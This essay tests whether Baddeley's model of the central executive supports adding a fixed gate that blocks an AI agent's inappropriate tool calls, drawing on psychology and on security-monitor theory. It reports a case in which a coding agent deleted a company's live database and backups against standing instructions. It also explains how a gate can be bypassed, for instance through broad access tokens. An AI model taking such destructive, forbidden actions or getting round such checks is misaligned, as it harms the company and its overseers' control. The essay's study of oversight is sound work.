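# Baddeley's central executive as a model for a fixed layer that blocks an AI agent's inappropriate actions

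## The argument from the human executive to a software gate

The central executive is part of a theory of working memory that the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. Working memory is the system that briefly holds information and works on it during a task, such as adding up a bill in one's head. The central executive is its control part, a limited capacity for directing attention. In popular descriptions it also stops people from doing things they should not do, and some writers on artificial intelligence have taken it as a model for software. They cite the human mind as evidence that an AI system that learned its behaviour from data needs a supervisor.

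### The 1974 model

A few patients who could hold only two digits in mind got on well; one was an efficient secretary and another ran a shop. This puzzled Baddeley and Hitch because many psychologists took short-term memory to be a single store on which thinking in general depended. They had no such patients, so they loaded the memories of student volunteers, who solved grammatical reasoning problems while trying to recall strings of spoken digits (Baddeley, 2012, *Working Memory*). Longer strings slowed the students down, by around 50% at the heaviest load, but their error rate stayed at about 5%. If the digits had been filling the one store that reasoning needed, the students should have done far worse. Baddeley and Hitch therefore split the system into a controller, called the central executive, and two temporary stores. The phonological loop holds speech and sound, and the visuo-spatial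 sketchpad holds what things look like and where they are.

That experiment was about storage, and no participant had to hold back an inappropriate action. The theory has also changed since then. *Awareness as the heart of working memory* (Allen, Baddeley and Hitch) still describes the original model as an executive controlling two stores, but it puts a further component, the "awareness buffer", at the focal point of working memory.

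Most readers encounter the idea of suppression in an online encyclopedia. Its article on working memory lists among the executive's responsibilities directing attention to what is relevant, suppressing "irrelevant information and inappropriate actions", and coordinating mental processes when a person does several tasks at once. The encyclopedia's contributors wrote this summary, and Baddeley drew up his own lists of executive functions. But the argument for a software supervisor depends heavily on the words "inappropriate actions".

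### An agent that tidies a company's storage

An agent here is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. Most current agents have a language model at their core, and the survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) lists their usual actions as invoking external tools, running code and operating interfaces. Such an agent is "learned" because its behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from hand-written rules. A tool call is one action that the agent proposes, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

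Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its cloud storage and reduce the bill. The agent sorts the folders by size and by when they were last opened, then proposes a tool call to delete an enormous folder that nobody has opened for fourteen months. The folder holds the only backup of the company's customer records. People rarely open a backup until they need it, so the size and disuse that make this folder look like rubbish are also normal for a backup in good order.

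A gate is software that checks each tool call an agent proposes against fixed, hand-written rules, and allows or blocks it before it runs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) divides this process into three steps. The language model proposes an action from a finite list. A checker that contains no language model then allows or denies the action, using facts such as the user's identity and the scope of the session. Only if the checker allows the action does another program turn it into a real tool call. In the storage example, the agent could still write that the folder should be deleted, but a rule such as "refuse to delete any folder unless a second verified copy exists" would block the deletion.

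Gates can be very small. The one in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) has a single hard rule, which blocks any call that would change a record until the agent has verified the user's identity.

A learned guard is a trained model that does the gate's job by judgement. It might read the proposed deletion, the company's request and a sample of the folder's contents, then estimate whether the deletion is a mistake. It could recognise a backup that nobody had labelled as one, but it could also make errors that no one can find by reading a rule.

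Some systems fall in between. In *Sapien* (2026), the rules hold for the whole task, as a gate's would, but a language model writes them. Before the agent starts work, the model reads the task and the tool documentation and writes a policy. An enforcer then checks every proposed call against that policy and sends any refusal back to the agent so that it can try something else.

A case similar to the storage example occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent deleted the live database and all its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's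 Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

Those instructions were not a gate, because they could only influence which action the model picked, and a gate acts after the model has picked. The company's head, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) gives his reasons: the storage provider let a single call wipe a volume without confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and the agent's access tokens carried broad permissions. A rule refusing every volume deletion would have stopped that call, provided the call had to pass through the rule, but it would also stop people from deleting volumes that nobody wants. Every rule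 of this kind risks some false blocks, which are appropriate actions that a gate or guard stops.

### The proposal and its premises

Unlike Crane's diagnosis, John Sowa's version of the proposal draws on the brain. Sowa is a computer scientist whose career includes thirty years of research and development at IBM (*John F. Sowa*). On 1 May 2024 he spoke at an online session on risks and ethics (Ontolog Forum, *ConferenceCall 2024 05 01*, 2024). The session was part of the Ontology Summit, a series of meetings for people who build formal classifications of knowledge. In a mailing-list message that day, he repeated his point from the session that "a reliable, dependable, trustworthy AI system must have a central executive". This part would monitor all developments and make the final decisions about what to do. He named Baddeley and Hitch as the source of the idea and referred readers to the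 encyclopedia for more.

Another speaker had suggested restricting a generative system to "safe" information. Sowa objected that this would severely limit the system and still not stop a combination of safe actions from doing damage in circumstances outside its training. His objection is a reason to supervise actions as well as inputs. The backup folder is a fairly good example, because sorting folders by age is harmless and deleting an old one usually is too, but the two together can do damage.

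Sowa was asking for a good deal more than a gate, though. His executive has goals and ethical principles and can call on whatever knowledge a decision requires. Elsewhere on the mailing list, in a thread that ran through April and May, Sowa (2024), in *The central executive*, compares it to the chief executive of a corporation. To get from there to a fixed layer that blocks actions takes several further steps, which his messages do not spell out. Written in full, the argument runs like this:

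1. People have an executive that suppresses inappropriate actions.
2. This executive is separate from the processes that produce those actions.
3. It works by vetoing outputs: another process comes up with an action, and the executive stops it or lets it through.
4. A learned agent lacks an equivalent.
5. A fixed software part could do the same job.

Therefore, a gate should be added to the learned agent.

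Premise 1 is close to the encyclopedia wording and supports very little on its own. A careful employee in the agent's place might hover over the delete button and then leave the folder alone. A separate executive may have vetoed an impulse to delete, in which case premises 2 and 3 describe the employee correctly. Or the employee may have learned to check for copies as a routine part of deleting things, and so never had an impulse to delete this folder. Either way, the backup survives and a casual observer would say that the employee had suppressed an inappropriate action. Only the veto looks like a gate. If the checking was part of the routine, the obvious lesson for AI is to train the agent better.

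There is some direct evidence on premise 4, which is about agents. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave language models tests that psychologists use to measure working memory and other executive functions. The models scored below published human norms on the tests of those other functions, but low scores don't show that the models lack them entirely. They also consider whether the reasoning that newer models write before answering could serve as a central executive. If it can, the agent already has some form of central executive, of uncertain quality, and the question becomes whether a gate adds enough to it.

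"The same job" in premise 5 could mean two things. One is refusing a class of deletions that somebody thought of in advance. The other is noticing that a particular deletion is a bad idea in a situation nobody foresaw, which is closer to what Sowa wants and presumably to what people mean when they praise human self-control. A fixed rule is plainly a candidate for the first, narrower job.

Michael DeBellis, another member of the forum, challenged Sowa on the wider one. He argued that a supervisor that corrects a language model must understand everything the model understands and answer at least as well, or it will sometimes overrule right answers. But if such a supervisor existed, there would be no reason to keep the language model. Sowa replied that a chief executive is not the cleverest or best-informed person in the company, and relies on a network of people who know more. A gate would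 not make the language model redundant, because a rule against deleting last copies could never tidy the storage by itself. DeBellis's worry about overruling right answers still applies to a gate, since it can block actions it should allow.

The five premises also don't entail the conclusion. All five could be true and the gate could still do more harm than good, for example by refusing so many deletions that the storage bill never fell. The word "should" in the conclusion is justified only if the harm a gate prevents outweighs the useful work it blocks, and Baddeley's theory provides no evidence about that.

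### Three uses of the analogy

Sowa's thread contains three uses of the analogy, and each requires different premises to be true.

The least demanding use of the model is as a source of design ideas. On 11 May 2024 Sowa advised anyone who wanted a central executive to "just write a top-level program" that controls the rest of the system. A programmer can take that advice without holding any particular view of the frontal lobes, and the program might still be worth having even if premises 1 to 3 were all false. The claims about software in premises 4 and 5 still matter, but the programmer can test them by running the agent with and without the gate. Gary Berg-Cross, a cognitive psychologist on the forum, had made a similar point the day before, that artificial systems need not follow the biological arrangement of networks and functions.

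Baddeley's view of theory is fairly favourable to this use, since he treats a theory as a kind of map that organises existing knowledge and proves useful by raising fruitful questions. But people can take different things from the same theory. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) also draws on Baddeley's model, and takes from it a distinction between volatile and durable memory. CoALA, an earlier framework for language agents, took a set of memories from cognitive psychology but nothing resembling a gate, and the survey criticises it for having no hierarchy of authority to determine which module may license an action.

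A bolder use treats the human case as evidence that the design will work. Sowa came close to this on 5 May, when he wrote that related control functions go back to the earliest bacteria, worms and fish, so there must be something fundamental about them, and that AI systems lack them "at their peril". Human success supports a gate only if all five premises hold. People must succeed by means of something gate-like (premises 1 to 3), the agent must not already have it (premise 4), and fixed software must be able to reproduce whatever made it work (premise 5).

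Without premises 2 and 3, the same human evidence can support a different design. *Think Before You Act* (2026) also starts from human inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an impulse in favour of a response that follows the rules. But it describes human self-government as mainly internal, with people checking an intended action against rules they have absorbed, so it places the control inside the agent's reasoning. The software gate proposal has much the same starting point but places the control on the other side of the boundary between the agent and its tools.

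*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) provides direct evidence about gates by testing fixed checks on an agent's tool calls. Its claim is deliberately narrow. A gate can guarantee that a forbidden action does not go through, but the agent may still fail at its task. An argument based on this evidence does not need evidence from the brain and can drop premises 1 to 3.

The remaining use is explanation. When someone on the forum doubted that the brain has any central executive, Sowa answered on 10 April that nothing else could account for so many neurons working together towards a common end. The equivalent claim about AI would be that the agent tried to delete the backup because it has no central executive. This claim requires premises 1 to 4, and also that the missing executive actually caused the error. It does not require premise 5, because one can explain a failure without offering a repair.

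Lars Ludwig, also a cognitive psychologist, thought the explanation was empty even for people. Saying that a person decides well because an executive inside them makes the decisions doesn't explain how the executive decides. It only assumes a homunculus, a little man in the head. Sowa replied that the homunculus was a philosophers' concept, unrelated to what psychologists and neuroscientists study. Ludwig was not persuaded, and five days later he advised dropping the central executive altogether.

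Software has a version of the same problem, but its code can be inspected. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) audits 25 modules in a single agent system, many of them named after parts or functions of the brain. The "thalamic filter" consisted of text-pattern matching and a fixed routing table, with no working connection to the rest of the system. The "hemisphere coordination" module used a random number as its measure of originality. "Attention competition" contained a real algorithm for allocating attention, but nobody had connected it to the system. Text-pattern matching may be a good way to protect a backup folder, but if a module called "central executive" refuses the deletion, the explanation is the pattern it matched, and would be the same under any other name.

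## What Baddeley says the central executive does

Premise 1 is that people have an executive that suppresses inappropriate actions. Baddeley's own writings support this less consistently than the encyclopedia does. He has revised his account of the executive several times in fifty years, and for much of that time his experiments on it dealt with memory and attention.

### A workspace for reasoning

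In the 1974 experiments, Baddeley and Hitch gave students reasoning problems about the order of two letters. A student might read "A is not preceded by B", see the letters AB, and press a key for true or false. At first, students also had to remember one or two letters, which had no detectable effect on their speed, but remembering six items slowed them down. In the third experiment, twelve undergraduates took 2.79 seconds per problem when they kept quiet and 4.27 seconds, or 53% longer, when they had to keep repeating six random digits aloud.

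Their error rates were 8.1% in silence and 10.3% with the digits. Both are higher than the 5% Baddeley gave in 2012 for a study with digit strings of varying length, but the pattern is similar. Students who counted from one to six over and over, which involves as much speech but very little remembering, took 3.22 seconds, so the talking was not the main problem.

The second experiment is more informative about control. Two groups of twelve students heard six letters, solved a problem, and then tried to recall the letters. One group was told to treat the two tasks as equally important. They reasoned almost as fast as they did without the letters (3.46 seconds against 3.27) but recalled only 3.7 of the six. The other group was told that their reasoning times would count only if their recall was perfect. They recalled 5.0 letters, but their reasoning time rose from 2.73 seconds without the letters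 to 4.73 with them. So people could shift effort between the tasks when they had a reason to. Baddeley and Hitch proposed a limited "work space" that people divide between storage and processing. In their account, the executive part of the system set up the rehearsal of digits, retrieved them from the speech store, and took on more of the storage when that store overflowed.

None of this is suppression of an action, though one passage in the chapter comes close. People in a digit experiment almost never answer with a letter. Baddeley and Hitch thought this was probably because the executive applies "retrieval rules", which use what the experiment allows to interpret a fading memory. Someone who remembers only an "ee" sound will answer "three" and not "B". They called the answers that people avoid "completely inappropriate responses", which is similar to the encyclopedia's wording. But these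 are errors of memory, and Baddeley and Hitch did not say whether the letter comes to mind and gets rejected or never comes to mind at all. They also admitted that they had so far done little to investigate the executive.

### A borrowed theory of action

They also did little over the next decade. Baddeley recalls in *Investigating the Episodic Buffer* that he finished the first draft of his 1986 book on working memory before noticing that he had left out the central executive. Rather than start again, he looked for a theory to borrow. Most theories of attention at the time were about perception, such as how people pick out one voice among several. He needed a theory about the control of action and found only one, by Donald Norman and Tim Shallice.

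Norman and Shallice wanted to explain everyday slips and the difficulty some people have controlling their actions after frontal lobe damage. In their theory, habit controls most of what people do. Familiar cues trigger schemas, which are learned routines for thought or action. When habit cannot handle a situation, a second controller, the supervisory attentional system, takes over. Baddeley's example is the drive to work. A well-learned schema can handle the usual route, but the driver needs the supervisor when the road is closed. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2025), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, describe the supervisor as biasing how active the competing schemas are and monitoring whether this succeeds.

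This is how the control of action entered Baddeley's theory. A driver who resists the habit of turning into the closed road is a fair example of a person suppressing an inappropriate action, so premise 1 has some support from 1986 on. But Norman and Shallice developed this explanation to account for slips and the effects of brain damage. Baddeley's experiments with digits and reasoning did not test it or depend on it.

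### The four capacities

In *Exploring the Central Executive* (1996), Baddeley tried to specify what the executive does. Robert Logie, a psychologist who has often worked with him, says Baddeley first rejected two approaches. One was to define the executive by its location in the frontal lobes. Baddeley thought this would show where control happens but very little about how it works, and he proposed the name "dysexecutive syndrome" so that doctors could describe patients by what they had trouble doing. The other was to look for a general factor in people's scores on many tests. Logie writes in *Retiring the central executive* (2016) that the scores available around that time correlated too weakly to support a single executive ability.

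Baddeley asked what any adequate executive would need to be able to do, and proposed four capacities. He described them again in 2012 in slightly different terms.

| The capacity in 1996 | The same capacity in 2012 | Evidence or example given in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate two separate tasks | Divide attention between two targets or streams | People with Alzheimer's disease have particular trouble doing two tasks at once |
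| Switch retrieval strategies, as in random generation | Switch between tasks | Alternating between adding and subtracting |
| Attend to one stimulus and inhibit the disrupting effect of others | Focus attention | Chess suffers when players have less attention to give it |
| Hold and manipulate information in long-term memory | Link working memory to long-term memory | People recall about 5 unrelated words but about 15 in a sentence |

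The 1996 list mentions inhibition once, and only for the effect of a distracting stimulus. That covers the encyclopedia's "irrelevant information" but not its "inappropriate actions". An employee tidying the company's storage would use this kind of inhibition to keep a pop-up message from interrupting the work, not to decide against a deletion. By 2012 the description says "focus attention" instead and no longer includes the word "inhibit".

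Baddeley came to believe that there is probably no single executive capacity for switching tasks. He reports that when people alternated between addition and subtraction, repeating an irrelevant sound aloud interfered with them a great deal, and a task that also loaded the executive interfered only a little more. Later work by others also helped persuade him.

Suppressing responses is not on the list, but it was still connected to the executive Baddeley described in 1996, because the task he used that year to study switching constantly requires it.

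### Random generation

In random generation, people produce digits or letters in as random an order as they can, usually at a set pace. This is hard because runs such as "1, 2, 3" are so well practised that people have to hold them back. Baddeley, Duncan and Emslie (1992), in *The Central Executive Component of Working Memory*, thought the task loads the executive because people must constantly produce new responses that do not follow a stock pattern. Baddeley, Emslie and colleagues (1998), in *Random generation and the executive control of working memory*, found that people's sequences became more predictable as the pace increased, whether they spoke digits or pressed keys.

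This is probably the best support for premise 1 in Baddeley's own research. Saying "3" after "1, 2" is a habitual action that the instructions make inappropriate, and people can often avoid it. In *Cognitive Control in the Generation of Random Sequences*, Cooper (2011) built a computer model of how they might do so, based on the account that Baddeley and his colleagues gave in 1998.

In Cooper's model, one process proposes a response, normally by applying a schema, such as "pick the next letter along", to the previous response. The proposal waits in a one-item buffer while a second process checks whether it looks random enough. This check is a single fixed rule that rejects any response still in the model's record of recent ones. If the response passes, the model produces it. Otherwise, a third process inhibits it and switches to another schema, and the cycle begins again.

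Cooper's model works almost like a gate, in which a fixed rule allows or blocks each proposed action before it happens. This makes it a better place than the encyclopedia to look for support for premise 3, that the executive works by vetoing outputs. But a rejection in the model also changes the routine that proposes actions, whereas a bare gate leaves the agent unchanged. A more basic limitation is that the model shows how people could do the task, and other mechanisms might produce the same sequences.

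The human data came from 36 people, who used a mouse to choose among ten letters arranged like a clock face. Two of the ten letters are next to the one just chosen, so a random sequence would move to a neighbour 20% of the time. People did so 25.9% of the time when this was their only task. They then repeated it while doing a second task aloud:

- A go/no-go task, in which people respond to some signals and hold back on others, raised the share of neighbours to 33.4%. Cooper chose it to occupy response inhibition, the ability to withhold or cancel an action.
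- A digit-switching task, which he chose to occupy the ability to shift between tasks, raised it to 32.8%.
- A 2-back task, in which people compare each item with the one two places earlier, raised it to 42.4%. This one occupies memory for recent events.

The memory task disrupted people's avoidance of neighbouring letters the most, whereas one would expect the go/no-go task to do so if people avoided those letters mainly by inhibiting them. The memory task might simply have been the hardest of the three, which would confound the comparison. But Cooper's model still makes the memory explanation plausible. He ran a version with a strong habit of choosing opposite and neighbouring letters, and varied how quickly it lost its record of recent choices. Neighbours made up 28.1% of its choices when the record had a half-life of 40 processing cycles and 43.3% when the half-life was 10, although the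 inhibiting process was the same in both cases.

So a check can fail because the information it relies on has been lost, even when the ability to block still works. A gate has the same weakness, since a rule that requires a second copy is reliable only if the company's record of its copies is accurate.

People also held back responses that they should have allowed. A random sequence drawn from ten letters repeats the previous letter 10% of the time, but Cooper's participants repeated it only 1.4% of the time. Perhaps they suppressed repeats too eagerly, or perhaps they misjudged what a random sequence looks like. Either way, the result resembles a false block, so the human executive seems to make this kind of error too.

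Towse and Cheshire, in *Random number generation and working memory*, tried to separate suppression from memory more directly. Across two experiments, they analysed the sequences of 48 people who called out random numbers in time with a tone. Half had to avoid saying certain marked numbers, while the other half could say them but had to tap the desk each time. Both groups' use of adjacent numbers rose by about the same amount when there were two marked numbers rather than none. Remembering the marked numbers seems to have been enough to cause the increase, and suppressing them had no measurable further effect. This conflicts with an earlier study by Towse and another colleague, which found more adjacent numbers under suppression.

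The people who had to avoid numbers broke the rules of the task more often than the people who tapped. "Never say 4" is about as simple as a rule can be, and software could easily follow it. A gate should therefore follow narrow rules like this one better than the human faculty it supposedly copies.

### An executive with no storage

*The episodic buffer* (2000) addresses a problem created by Baddeley's 1986 version of the executive. That version treated the executive as pure attention, with no storage of its own, which left only two temporary stores, one for speech and one for images. These could not explain how well people remember meaningful material. Most people start making mistakes after five or six unrelated words, but can repeat sentences of sixteen words or more. One patient whose span for unrelated words was a single word could repeat a five-word sentence. The problem also extended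 beyond repeating words. Baddeley cites a man with dense amnesia who could keep track of the cards in a hand of bridge, and who won the rubber with his partner.

Baddeley added a fourth component, the episodic buffer, to join sounds, images and knowledge from long-term memory into single episodes and hold them in a limited store. He acknowledged that one could see it as either a new component or a part split off from the older executive.

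After the change, the executive directs attention but stores nothing, so whatever a person needs to know to recognise an action as inappropriate, such as which folder is the only backup, would have to be stored elsewhere in the system.

In his diagrams from this period, Baddeley also classes attention as a "fluid" capacity, which learning changes only indirectly, while language and other "crystallized" systems accumulate knowledge. A fixed capacity for attention differs from a fixed set of rules, so this classification is not in itself an argument for a fixed supervisor. The employee had to learn that companies need backups, and that knowledge is crystallized.

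### The job specification

The clearest textual support for premise 1 is the "job specification" that Hitch and colleagues wrote for the central executive in 2025. For the control of action, they list setting and monitoring goals, initiating, coordinating, inhibiting and updating. They also list inhibiting among its duties in emotion. Its duties in perception and cognition range from zooming attention to planning.

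Baddeley and his co-authors stated that the executive inhibits actions, but they qualified this heavily. They offered the lists to give an intuitive idea of how varied the functions are, did not claim that the lists were definitive, and thought that few of the functions had been adequately studied. They also wrote that people can sometimes carry out the same processes automatically and without awareness. An employee who checks for copies out of habit could therefore avoid the bad deletion with little or no help from the executive.

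Like Sowa, they compare the executive to the management of a large organisation. Their example is a national government, which delegates routine work and takes a matter back when something unexpected happens. In the storage example, most deletions would go ahead without review, and an unusual one would be referred to the executive. A gate, by contrast, checks every call and can identify unusual ones only by its rules.

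A year later the same three psychologists revised the model again. Allen and colleagues renamed the episodic buffer the "awareness buffer", because they now think its main function is to hold whatever a person is conscious of. They describe the executive as closely linked to this buffer but separate from it. This boundary between attention and a memory store does not establish premise 2, which requires the executive to be separate from the processes that produce actions. Their example of inhibition by the executive is again the suppression of information, since the executive inhibits what is currently in the buffer so that something else can take its place.

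The two papers also conflict on whether the executive's work is conscious. The 2025 paper says that "executive processes are conscious and explicit". The 2026 paper describes the executive's processing operations as implicit, with effects that reach consciousness only when they activate something in the awareness buffer. The earlier sentence may have meant the results of the processes, but it doesn't read that way. The later version weakens any argument from introspection. Someone who hovers over the delete button and then moves away may feel that they vetoed an impulse. If the operations are implicit, that person is aware of the outcome but cannot directly observe whether a veto produced it.

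### The homunculus

Baddeley himself wrote in 1996 that critics could see the executive as "little more than a homunculus", an objection to his theory that Sowa later dismissed as a matter for philosophers. The problem is that if a controller in the mind decides which actions to suppress, something has to control the controller. Logie points out that this leads to an endless hierarchy of little men.

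Baddeley replies that a homunculus, or "little man", can be useful as a marker for what still needs explaining, as long as nobody mistakes it for an explanation. He says researchers should list the jobs it does, explain them one at a time, and eventually stop using the homunculus.

The strategy has had some success. In 2000 Baddeley assumed that the executive was needed to bind separate features, such as a colour and a shape, into one remembered object. He and his colleagues tested this by having people remember coloured shapes while counting backwards, which occupies the executive. Counting made memory worse, but no more for the combinations than for colours or shapes alone. They concluded that this kind of binding is largely automatic, which left one fewer function to attribute to the executive.

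The reply is hard to fault as a defence of a research programme, but it does not support the analogy, because a software designer cannot copy a mechanism that nobody has yet described.

Logie thinks psychologists should now retire the idea of a central executive. He argues that control could emerge from many specialised abilities interacting, with nothing in charge of them, much as an insect colony functions without a manager. Part of his evidence is a brain-imaging study by Nijboer and colleagues, in which people did pairs of tasks at the same time. Performance dropped when the two tasks used overlapping brain areas and hardly dropped when they did not. The study found no area that seemed to control how people did two tasks at once.

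Baddeley accepts that nobody has fully developed computer models of self-organising control as an account of the human brain. He also accepts that treating the executive as a single capacity remains useful for some purposes, such as comparing people's overall ability.

Hitch and colleagues answered that retiring the central executive would be premature, because it is far from clear how a set of distributed processors would perform all the functions assigned to it. That is a reasonable objection, but it applies to their own theory too. They write that they cannot yet propose a framework covering the full range of executive functions, and that they still have trouble explaining limited attention in strictly mechanistic terms, without a homunculus. Neither side has an agreed account of how people inhibit actions.

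Logie counts the inhibition of distraction among the functions that research has identified, but he doubts that a single executive is responsible for it. If he is right, the human mind contains no supervisor for a designer to imitate, and premise 1 is true only in the weaker sense that people often manage not to do what they shouldn't.

### How much suppression the theory explains

Baddeley's theory is strongest at predicting when suppression will fail. If the executive has limited capacity, it should fail to suppress habits more often when another task is using that capacity or when time is short. The random generation experiments support this, since people fell back on stock patterns when they had to go faster or do a second task. By the same reasoning, an employee who clears out folders during a phone call is more likely to delete the backup than one who gives the job full attention. This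 prediction does not hold for a gate, which applies its rule the same way however busy the office is.

The theory explains much less about how suppression works. Its most detailed mechanisms are in the speech store, where computer models reproduce the mistakes people make in recalling lists, but Hitch and colleagues note that these models contain no executive control. Cooper's model does include a mechanism for inhibiting responses, but only for one rather artificial task. For action in general, Baddeley still relies on Norman and Shallice, so anyone who cites him on the suppression of inappropriate actions is relying on their account. Whether the human executive resembles a gate depends on how the supervisory system in their model works.

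The theory also doesn't explain how people know that an action is inappropriate. In random generation tasks, the experimenter decides this in advance by telling people to avoid patterns or not to say "4". Nobody has given the employee a similar instruction about an enormous folder that hasn't been opened for fourteen months.

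## What a fixed gate can enforce, and who decides what is inappropriate

Engineers who build gates, like the experimenters in random generation tasks, assume that somebody has already decided what is forbidden, and they try to guarantee that a program never does it. They began this work long before language models had access to tools, and their reasons for putting a separate checker in front of a program do not depend on how the brain works.

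### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's plan for doing this safely. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program. Keeping outsiders out would not stop such a user, so the panel recommended a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

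Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody it restricts can tamper with it.
- It runs on every attempt. If some programs bypass it, security depends on those programs too, and they have to meet the same standards.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed on these grounds. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, including when it was working on a user's behalf. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

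An AI agent takes the place of the untrusted user. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that computes the state each tool call would produce, then allows or blocks the call. A learned guard could also check every call, but nobody can test a large trained model completely, so it would not meet Anderson's size requirement.

Checking every attempt is hard when an agent can run its own commands. A rule that blocks the storage tool's delete function won't stop a short Python script from deleting the same folder. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) deal with this by running each command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system, while a local relay holds back its network requests. Their software records what the command asks the operating system to do and translates it into basic actions such as reading, copying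 and uploading. If the policy permits all of these actions, the software applies the changes; otherwise, it discards the layer.

Anderson also warned that there is little chance of making a system secure by retrofit, which counts against adding a gate to an existing agent. Adding the gate requires designing everything the agent can reach, though not redesigning the language model. If the agent holds an access token with broad permissions, as the PocketOS agent did, it may be able to call the storage provider without going through the gate.

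### Policies that a monitor can enforce

A monitor that meets all of Anderson's requirements still cannot enforce every policy. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits for monitors that follow a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

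Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, a narrower term than the everyday word "safety". A policy is a safety property if every sequence of actions that breaks it does so at a definite step, after a finite number of actions, and no later actions can make the sequence comply.

"Never delete the last copy of a folder" is a safety property. The violation happens at the moment of deletion, so a monitor can step in just before. "Back up every folder eventually" is not a safety property, because however long the agent has delayed, it could still make the backup later, so there is never a moment at which a monitor could detect a violation. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but it cannot make the seller serve. Similarly,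 a gate can stop the agent from deleting the backup, but it cannot make the agent reduce the storage bill.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "Back up every folder at least once a day" is a safety property because a missed day can't be undone. But the rule is broken when a day passes without a backup, and a monitor can't prevent that by stopping the agent.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "leak nothing" exactly. Suppose the agent reads a confidential price list and then emails a supplier. Whether the email reveals anything about the prices depends partly on what the agent would have written if the prices had been different. If it would have sent the same words, it has leaked nothing. The monitor sees only one run, so it cannot make that comparison. Engineers instead use a stricter rule that implies "leak nothing", such as "send no outside email after reading the price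 list". A monitor can enforce this rule, but will sometimes block a harmless email.

### Harm by combination

The price list rule also shows why a gate needs some memory. The agent may read the list, email a supplier, or email a supplier and then read the list. It may not email a supplier after reading the list, so the gate needs a record of whether the agent has read it.

A gate that checks each call in isolation must treat the same call the same way every time. It has to allow "read", because reading alone is harmless, and "send" for the same reason. It will therefore also allow "read, send", the sequence that leaks data. It can prevent the leak only by banning one of the two actions, which would stop the agent from doing work the company wants.

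One bit of memory is enough to solve this. The bit starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent reads the list, and the gate blocks emails to outside addresses whenever the bit is 1. Schneider used nearly the same example, a monitor with two states that forbids sending messages after reading a file.

His monitors end the whole program at the forbidden step. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, described a gentler machine in 2002, called a suppression automaton, which can drop a single action and let the program carry on. It has four parts, written (Q, q₀, δ, ω):

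- Q is the set of states the machine can be in.
- q₀ is the state it starts in.
- δ takes the proposed action and the current state, and gives the next state.
- ω takes the same two things and gives + if the action may go ahead or − if the machine should drop it.

If δ has no entry for some action in some state, the machine halts the program.

For the price list, Q is {0, 1} and q₀ is 0. Let the agent have three actions, namely "read" (open the price list), "send" (email an outsider) and "list" (show the contents of a folder). Reading gives δ(read, 0) = 1 and δ(read, 1) = 1, and the other two actions leave the state as it was. The value of ω is + everywhere except that ω(send, 1) = −. If the agent proposes "send, read, send, list", the machine runs like this:

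| Proposed action | State before | ω | What happens | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| send | 0 | + | The email goes out | 0 |
| read | 0 | + | The price list opens | 1 |
| send | 1 | − | Nothing | 1 |
| list | 1 | + | The folder contents appear | 1 |

The sequence that reaches the outside world is "send, read, list". The machine lets only one of the two "send" calls through, even if they are identical.

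This partly answers Sowa's objection that a combination of safe actions can do damage. A gate can block a harmful combination if someone has thought of it and written it down.

A single bit is crude, however, because it stops an agent that has read the price list from emailing a caterer about lunch. Sistla and colleagues instead attach a sensitivity label to each file. In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then tries the same upload command again. Copying a file also copies its label, so the software allows the first upload and denies the second. The agent could still upload other public files. But if the agent reads the inventory into its working context, the software gives the inventory's label to whatever the agent writes to a file afterwards, because any of it might derive from the inventory. Labels are therefore more precise than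 a single bit mainly when the agent moves files without reading them.

### Four ways to change a sequence of actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, compared four kinds of monitor by what they can do to a program's actions. The examples here apply these monitors to the storage agent.

| Monitor | What it can do | When the agent proposes a risky deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the program | Ends the clean-up |
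| Suppression automaton | Halt the program or drop an action | Skips the deletion and lets the clean-up continue |
| Insertion automaton | Halt the program or add actions | Copies the folder to another disk first, then lets the deletion run |
| Edit automaton | Halt the program, drop actions or add them | Holds the deletion back and carries it out later if approval arrives |

They also defined what it means to enforce a policy. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it leaves sequences that already obey the policy essentially unchanged. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Bauer and colleagues point out that a machine that halts on every input is sound for any policy that permits doing nothing. For the storage agent, that machine would protect the backup but never delete anything. Every false block is a failure of transparency, so a claim that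 a gate prevents some harm means little without knowing how many acceptable actions it also blocks.

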